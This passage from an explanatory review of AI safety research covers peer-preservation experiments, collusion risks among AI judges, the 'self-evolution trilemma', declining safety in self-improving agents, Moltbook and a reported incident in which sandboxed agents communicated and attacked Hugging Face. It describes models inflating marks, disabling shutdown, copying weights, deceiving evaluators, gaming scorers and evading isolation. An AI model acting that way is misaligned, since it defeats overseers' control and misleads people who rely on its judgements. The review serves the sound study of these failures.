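$$\text{inflation} = \frac{\text{inflated marks with shutdown policy}}{\text{runs with shutdown policy}} - \frac{\text{inflated marks without it}}{\text{runs without it}}$$

If an agent inflates the mark in 30 of 50 runs with the shutdown policy and in 10 of 50 without it, the rate is 60% − 20%, or 40 percentage points. Subtracting the 20% separates the policy's effect from ordinary leniency.

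All eight models protected the other agent in some way. They protected a trusted partner more, but they also protected one that had treated them badly. In other scenarios, models disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied the other agent's weights to another server, or followed the rules more closely when told that people were watching.

The abstract reports rates of up to 99%, but that figure covers all these behaviours, not just score inflation. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted partner in 99.7% of runs. When marking, Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for counting wrong answers as right, and wrote in its reasoning that this would lift the other agent above the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and call the shutdown "unethical". According to tportal's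 *AI agenti nisu neutralni*, a Croatian news report, GLM 4.7 most often relied on deception.

### Loyalty, role-play or unclear instructions

Several researchers doubted that the models were being loyal to one another. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai says he would expect models to protect each other because they learn from human text and people tend to do the same. Other critics suspect that the models recognised they were in a simulation. The models may also have been acting out a familiar plot in which a trusted partner faces shutdown, and Potter and colleagues themselves list role-play among the possible explanations.

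Potter replied, "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation", and said that the name describes only the outcome. This is a reasonable answer for anyone who relies on a mark, because an inflated mark misleads them whatever caused it. But the cause affects how often the problem will occur in practice. If the models were acting out a story, the problem may not arise when a judge receives a plain list of answers to mark.

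Unclear instructions are another possible explanation. A request to "help with" moving files, for example, may not rule out saving a file that looks valuable. This explanation is weaker when models grade factual answers, which are right or wrong, than when they score creativity, where a generous grade may be defensible.

Google DeepMind had found that models almost stopped scheming to save themselves once the prompts no longer stressed the importance of their goal. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. The prompts did, however, tell the agent that it needed no permission to complete its task, which might encourage it to act on its own judgement. The follow-up tests this and other explanations by changing part of the set-up:

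| Possible explanation | Change to the set-up |
|---|---|
| The instructions are unclear | The user or the company document explicitly forbids inflated grades |
| The invented company suggests a test | The model's real developer replaces OpenBrain |
| The games make trust seem important | The memory file describes chats about weather, travel and astronomy |
| Models protect their own kind | The other agent comes from a different model family |
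| The prompt encourages independence | The general advice on using tools and working without permission is gone |

Potter and colleagues also repeated the file-handling scenarios in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, programs that developers use to run agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently saved the other agent's weights. In 16 runs, agents noticed that the supposed weights were almost all zeros, but the researchers saw no major change in behaviour. The company and the memory file were still invented, so the repeat only partly answers the objection that the setting was artificial.

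*Peer Preservation in LLMs* describes an outside attempt to repeat the study with five of the original models, using 50 runs per condition. The judges again favoured the other agent, and more strongly when the memory file described a good relationship. The rates were harder to reproduce. GPT-5.2's and Claude Haiku 4.5's rates came within 10 percentage points of the originals, but Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own unchanged set-up, possibly because Google had altered the model in the meantime.

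The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low mark. The four models tested this way protected the employee about as much as they had protected an AI agent. This is evidence against the idea that AI systems are especially loyal to one another. The models may be more broadly reluctant to give a mark that harms someone, which would also matter when companies use them to assess staff.

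The replication examined Kimi K2.5's written reasoning to see whether unclear instructions explained its behaviour. In 99% of the runs in which it protected the other agent, the model wrote that this conflicted with its instructions and gave a reason for doing it anyway. This figure relies on GPT-4.1-mini's classification of the reasoning, and the reasons a model writes may not be what caused its behaviour.

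In a separate experiment, reported in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang had four models evaluate themselves when a low result meant shutdown. Mentioning another agent raised GPT-4o's self-protection rate from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. Yang also found that some models followed the instructions fully.

### Hiding the author and mixing the judges

Removing the author's name from a piece of work is easy, but the 2024 experiment suggests that it is not enough, since models could often recognise their own text without a name. A developer can also have another program reword the text before the judge sees it. King and Worthington did something similar by rewriting human reviews in the AI's style. However, rewording can change the quality of the work, and it leaves in place any mistake that author and judge share.

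Hiding the consequences of a mark from the judge may help more against protective marking. Potter and colleagues used a judge that had read nothing about shutdown as their baseline for measuring inflation, so a judge that doesn't know about the policy has no inflation by definition. One model could score the answers while a separate program applies the threshold, but this works only if the judge cannot find the policy elsewhere. In the experiments, the agents found it in the company's documents.

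A judge from another model family may also be less protective of the model it grades. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five models for behaviour that seemed to take other models' welfare into account. Two, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed more of it towards their own family. However, switching families would not remove a general reluctance to do harm, which the replication with human employees suggests some models have.

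Using different models as judges reduces shared errors only as far as their mistakes differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* gives a reason to avoid judges from the same company, but judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. A developer can measure this overlap by giving candidate judges questions with known answers and counting how often they make the same mistake. The judges should also vote before they see one another's verdicts, because a correct minority often gave way to the majority in Carro and colleagues' panels.

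If two judges on a panel of three always give the same verdict, the third can never change the majority vote, even if its errors are independent of theirs. It may be more useful to treat disagreement as a warning and have a person decide those papers. Two judges that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, will disagree on 32% of papers, and their shared verdict on the rest will be right about 94% of the time. If the judges shared all their errors, they would never disagree, so no papers would go to the person.

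### Paying judges for informative reports

Peer prediction is meant to get honest reports from judges when nobody knows the right answers. It rewards each judge for reports that help predict what other judges report. For a language model, this would be its reward in training.

Paying judges simply for agreeing would not work, because they could call every paper good and always agree. One form of peer prediction therefore subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway:

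$$\text{payment} = [a_i = b_i] - [a_j = b_k]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 if they don't. The first compares judge A's and judge B's verdicts on the same paper, $i$. The second compares A's verdict on one paper, $j$, with B's verdict on a different paper, $k$.

Suppose half the papers are good, and each judge's honest impression is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Half the papers also have a long abstract, which has nothing to do with their quality. If both judges follow the same strategy, they earn the following on average:

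| What both judges report | Match on the same paper | Match on different papers | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their honest impression | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| The opposite of their impression | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| "Good" if the abstract is long | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

If B is honest, A also earns the most by being honest. A would earn nothing by always reporting "good" or by basing its reports on the abstract's length, and it would earn −0.18 by reporting the opposite of its impression. Peer prediction therefore rewards honesty when the other judges are honest and the judges' impressions overlap because they all track quality.

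Judges A and B get almost three times as much reward when both follow the length of the abstract as when both judge honestly. They can do this without communicating or intending to collude. If B follows length rather than its honest impression more than about 26% of the time, A gets more reward by always following length than by being honest. Two copies of one model may share this habit from the start, and reinforcement learning would strengthen it because it increases their reward.

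The payment is also the same whether the judges collude or honestly make the same mistake. If both believe that papers with long abstracts are better, they earn the same 0.50 as colluding judges. Even when peer prediction works as intended, it rewards judges for reporting what they believe, which may be wrong.

Checking some verdicts against a person's can make honest judging earn more reward than judging by length, but only if the checks are frequent enough or the rewards on them large enough. Suppose a person judges a random tenth of the papers, and on those papers the reward is 0.5 for a correct verdict and −0.5 for a wrong one. An honest judge then averages 0.3 on the checked papers, while one that judges by length averages zero. With so few checks, judging by length still earns more overall, and the rewards on checked papers would have to be nearly ten times as large to change that.

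## Closed communities of agents that learn from one another

A closed loop can also contain a whole society of agents that learn from one another. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that such a society cannot stay safe. They name three properties that a developer might want:

- **Continuous self-evolution:** the agents keep improving through their own interactions.
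- **Complete isolation:** they receive no human labels or other outside correction.
- **Safety invariance:** they stay as close to human values as they were at the start.

Wang and colleagues claim that no society of agents can have all three, and call this the self-evolution trilemma. If they are right, a closed loop will eventually become unsafe no matter how well its developers trained the first models.

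### How the argument works

The argument first turns safety into a number. A language model gives every possible text a probability. Wang and colleagues imagine a reference distribution, $\pi^*$, which gives each text the probability it would have if a model followed human safety standards exactly. Nobody can write this distribution down, but the argument only needs it to exist and to put nearly all its probability on safe texts. If $P_t$ is the society's own distribution in round $t$, its distance from the standard is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

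$$D(\pi^* \,\|\, P_t) = \sum_z \pi^*(z) \log \frac{\pi^*(z)}{P_t(z)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions match and grows when the society rarely produces texts that are common under the standard. If the standard assigns 99% of its probability to safe texts, the divergence is at least 0.025 for a society that assigns them 95% and at least 0.18 for one that assigns them 80%.

In each round, the agents together produce $N$ texts, after any filtering of their own, and every agent trains to imitate them. Isolation means that the standard can affect the next round only through the agents' current state:

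$$\pi^* \to \Theta_0 \to \mathcal{D}_1 \to \Theta_1 \to \mathcal{D}_2 \to \cdots$$

Here $\Theta_t$ is the state of all the agents after round $t$, and $\mathcal{D}_t$ is the set of texts they trained on in that round. Mathematicians call such a sequence a Markov chain. Human values shaped $\Theta_0$ through the original safety training but have no influence afterwards. A theorem called the data-processing inequality then gives

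$$I(\pi^*; \Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*; \Theta_t)$$

The mutual information, $I$, measures how much someone could learn about the standard by examining the agents. Agents that learn only from one another cannot recover information about the standard that the whole group has lost, just as a photocopy of a photocopy cannot restore a detail missing from the first copy.

The last part of the argument concerns rare responses. If a kind of response has probability $p$, the chance that it is missing from $N$ samples is $(1-p)^N$. A safe response with a probability of 1 in 10,000, such as a warning about an unusual drug interaction, is missing from 10,000 samples about 37% of the time. When it is missing, nothing in that round's training directly maintains it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents gradually forget such responses. Unsafe texts may replace them, or the agents may settle on a narrow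 range of safe ones.

### Why the proof needs another assumption

The inequality implies that information about the standard cannot grow, but it can stay the same. Suppose the agents keep a list of safety rules in a file that training never changes. The file is part of their state, so they can keep learning in isolation without losing anything it contains.

An agent can also have information about a standard without following it. An agent that always did the opposite of what the standard required would have complete information about it. A model that knows a rule but often breaks it can improve by checking its answers against the rule, without learning anything new about what people want.

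Wang and colleagues get from the inequality to a decline by also assuming that, if no sample resembles a certain kind of behaviour, training lowers that behaviour's probability by a fixed fraction on average, apart from a small error term. Much depends on what counts as a resemblance, because a model that practises refusing one dangerous request may keep refusing quite different ones. In their abstract, they call a society with all three properties impossible, but the corollary at the end of their proof is only that isolated self-evolution "typically" moves towards less safety, and it applies only once parts of the safe behaviour have become very rare.

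Sampling alone can eliminate rare responses. Suppose a model copies frequencies exactly, so a response that appears twice in 10,000 samples has a probability of 2 in 10,000 in the next round. A response that starts at 1 in 10,000 has about a 91% chance of disappearing for good within 20 rounds. In the other 9% of cases, it becomes about 11 times as common on average, because sampling doesn't change a response's expected frequency.

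Rare unsafe responses disappear at the same rate as rare safe ones, so sampling alone narrows the agents' behaviour without making it less safe on average. The safe share falls only if something else favours unsafe responses, such as a judge that rewards finishing a task and never rewards refusing one. The divergence from the standard rises even without such a bias, because it also counts missing safe texts. It would rise, for example, if the agents lost only the ability to write sonnets.

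Wang and colleagues also compare safety to physical order, which decays in a closed system that gets no energy from outside. They describe a safe society as having low entropy, meaning that it concentrates probability on relatively few texts. But an agent that repeats one sentence forever also has almost no entropy, and one of their remedies raises the agents' entropy by making their outputs more varied.

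### Does a fixed rule break the isolation?

Absolute Zero uses a Python interpreter as an outside standard for programming, but the interpreter cannot check whether a request is harmful. By Wang and colleagues' definition, such a system is still isolated from the safety standard.

As one remedy, Wang and colleagues propose an outside verifier that removes unsafe texts before the agents train on them. In its simplest form, the verifier applies fixed rules that people write in advance, such as a list of forbidden words. These rules are harder to classify. The society is not isolated if they count as outside help, but if they count as part of its starting state, it is isolated and never loses the information in them. Either way, people write the rules once and need not intervene again, so the trilemma does not prove that a safe society needs continuous human supervision.

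Fixed rules, however, cannot cover dangers that their writers did not foresee, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They are also vulnerable to reward hacking, as the grading in OpenAI's early self-play games was.

### Twenty rounds of self-evolution

Wang and colleagues tested two systems built on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds each. In the first, a questioner and a solver trained each other by reinforcement learning. In the second, agents discussed a topic and stored a summary in memory.

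After each round, the researchers tried to get the models to answer 50 harmful requests, using an automated attack that searches for wording to get past their refusals. They also tested truthfulness with 817 questions on subjects such as health and law.

| Measure | Reinforcement learning | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | Rose steadily | Rose more slowly |
| Harmfulness, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme) | Rose from 3.6 to 4.1 | Rose less |
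| Truthfulness | Fell | Fell more steeply |

Harmfulness rises by an average of 0.025 points per round, with larger fluctuations in the middle rounds. The starting score of 3.6 was already high, so the attack was getting past much of the model's safety training before self-evolution began.

These results fit the theory, but they do not show that isolation caused the decline. Showing that would require a comparison with a similar system that trained for just as long but received some outside correction. The first system follows Dr. Zero, a design for agents that search for information. If Wang and colleagues kept the search, their agents were also learning from outside material.

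### Safety can fall without isolation

Other agents have become less safe while learning from tasks that people designed. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless web tasks and let them store notes on what had worked, without changing the models' weights. They then measured how often the agents carried out harmful tasks in a web browser. As a control, they replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length.

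| Model | No notes | With notes from harmless tasks | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The control makes it unlikely that longer prompts explain the increase. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of it to the notes' content, which describes how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. Giving an agent more notes at a time made it less safe, even though each note was harmless. In a simulated household, the rate of harmful actions rose early and then mostly levelled off, though it rose further in runs of more than 800 steps.

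When the researchers added notes about refusing harmful tasks, the agents became safer but also completed fewer harmless tasks. The content of the experience therefore affected the agents' behaviour, as we would expect from the sampling argument if something in the loop favoured action over refusal.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found similar problems in several kinds of self-improving system. One coding agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it spent three rounds solving real software problems and summarising its strategies, and 54.4% afterwards. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

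In another experiment, a customer-service agent stayed safe for many rounds and then suddenly became unsafe at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating from a simulated customer, and begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. The exact timing is uncertain because the researchers checked its safety only every ten rounds, with ten questions each time. The cause here was a single misleading reward rather than the slow loss of rare behaviours.

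Choosing among several outputs can also reduce safety. Shao and colleagues used a program to search for the best way to organise a coding agent. In the winning design, the agent wrote three solutions and selected one. It refused 5.6% of requests for harmful code, compared with 36.3% for the original single-step design. This was because the selector tended to pick more detailed answers, including harmful ones.

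*SEABench* (2026) criticises this study for not showing that individual failures resulted from self-evolution rather than chance or some other cause. The length-matched control by Zhao and colleagues answers part of that criticism for agents with memories.

Self-improvement can also aim directly at safety. In *SafeEvolve*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) use evidence from an agent's completed tasks to update both the model and its safety instructions. They report a better balance between safety and usefulness than existing methods, so self-improvement does not have to make an agent less safe.

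### When training leaves safety intact

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may also do little harm to safety. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on mathematics or code. The share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points in models trained with checkable rewards, but rose by about 25 points in two models trained to imitate worked solutions.

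Cho and colleagues explain why safety might survive when reinforcement learning gives more weight to successful answers. Suppose there are two groups of answers, successful and unsuccessful, and half of each group is safe. Doubling the weight of the successful group leaves the share of safe answers at 50%. But if only a quarter of the successful answers are safe, compared with three quarters of the unsuccessful ones, the same change lowers the safe share from 50% to about 42%. In general, the change in safety is at most

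$$\frac{|\text{Cov}(s,w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]}, \qquad w = e^{g/\beta}$$

where $s$ is the chance that a way of answering is safe, $g$ is its chance of success and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The covariance, Cov, is zero if safety and success are unrelated.

The average combines models that changed in opposite directions. One mathematics model with little safety training gave harmful answers to 63% of requests in the largest test set before it was trained with checkable rewards, and the trained versions did so for 38% and 53%. For a 32-billion-parameter model that had already learned to follow instructions, the rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, although its results on four smaller sets barely changed.

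Absolute Zero is another counterexample, because its rewards are also checkable. Shao and colleagues tested its models before and after self-training and found that all of them had become less safe. Safety declined gradually when they repeated the training for 200 steps and measured it every ten. Brief safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. The Absolute Zero models wrote their own problems, while Cho and colleagues used human-written ones, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show that this caused the decline.

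### Model collapse and old data

The loss of rare responses also appears in research on model collapse, which is when generative models get worse as each generation trains on more output from earlier ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error when the data follow a bell curve and each generation's output completely replaces the previous data. This bound initially grows with the square of the number of generations.

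*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurs when synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. Suppose a society of agents starts with 10,000 human examples, one of which shows a rare safe response, and adds 10,000 texts of its own each round. After 20 rounds, human examples make up less than 5% of the collection, but every new model can still learn from the rare one. *Position* (2025), a paper about what "model collapse" means, notes that the share of real data can fall towards zero without the error growing indefinitely.

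*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. But its experiment kept the total at 500 examples, so each synthetic example replaced a real one. The two sides also use different tests, and a mixture can pass the first but fail the second. The first is whether errors keep growing from generation to generation, and the second is whether a model does worse than one trained only on real data.

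Wang and colleagues' proof assumes that each agent trains only on the latest round's texts. A society of agents could instead keep its original human examples of safe behaviour and train on them again in every round, which would need no new human input. This remedy is unproven, because research on model collapse mostly measures how well models reproduce data, not whether they act safely, and reinforcement learning could still reward unsafe behaviour that the old examples discourage.

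### What Moltbook can show

Wang and colleagues' other evidence comes from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. As on Reddit, agents post, comment and vote in groups organised by topic. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cites reports of more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, but warns that the platform's novelty and rapid growth make its data hard to interpret.

On Moltbook, agents invented a religion called Crustafarianism and wrote scriptures for it. Some agents praised a call to free AI from human control, and others added details to a plan for destroying civilisation. One agent proposed replacing English with a language of 256 symbols, and others suggested improvements. Wang and colleagues interpret such cases as signs that a closed society is losing touch with facts and safety rules.

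The forum Moltbook is a poor example of a closed society. People set up its agents and can tell them what to post, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as having no human users in the interaction loop. The security company Wiz called it "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control" in the title of a report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). Nobody can therefore tell from the text alone whether a post about overthrowing humanity came from a person's instructions.

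An agent that reads about Crustafarianism on Moltbook may discuss it in its next comment or save a note about it, but its weights stay the same. Wang and colleagues' proof concerns agents that train on one another's texts in every round, and taking part in Moltbook does not involve such training.

The cases also lack a comparison with the same models given the same prompts outside the forum, which researchers would need to show that a closed community made agents less safe. A language model asked to join in a joke about a lobster religion might do so in any setting. Some of the examples are also ambiguous. When one agent posted what looked like a secret access key, others joked about it but also warned against using it and advised replacing it. Wang and colleagues classify this as collusion, although the advice was sensible.

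It is unclear how much the agents on Moltbook influenced one another. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) considers whether they were superficially imitating human social media, without sustained exchange, or showing social behaviour unlike that of people.

### The Hugging Face incident

Agents influenced one another with more serious consequences in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing their ability to exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works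 at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they began looking for ways to get a passing score anyway. They shared discoveries and divided the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Together they achieved things that a single agent probably could not have. The investigators judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers.

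In this test, the agents learned from one another through messages over several days, whereas Wang and colleagues' theory describes repeated retraining. They expect isolation to cause harm because an isolated society receives no correction from outside, but these agents caused harm after getting around the barriers meant to separate them. Clear limits on what the agents could reach mattered more in this case than whether their model of human values had faded.

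The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand complete transcripts. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report but that, apart from exceptions they note, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Their account of the agents' motives relies on the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

That reasoning shows the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they thought the research would help the group and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. A test of whether they knew the rules would therefore not have predicted what they did.
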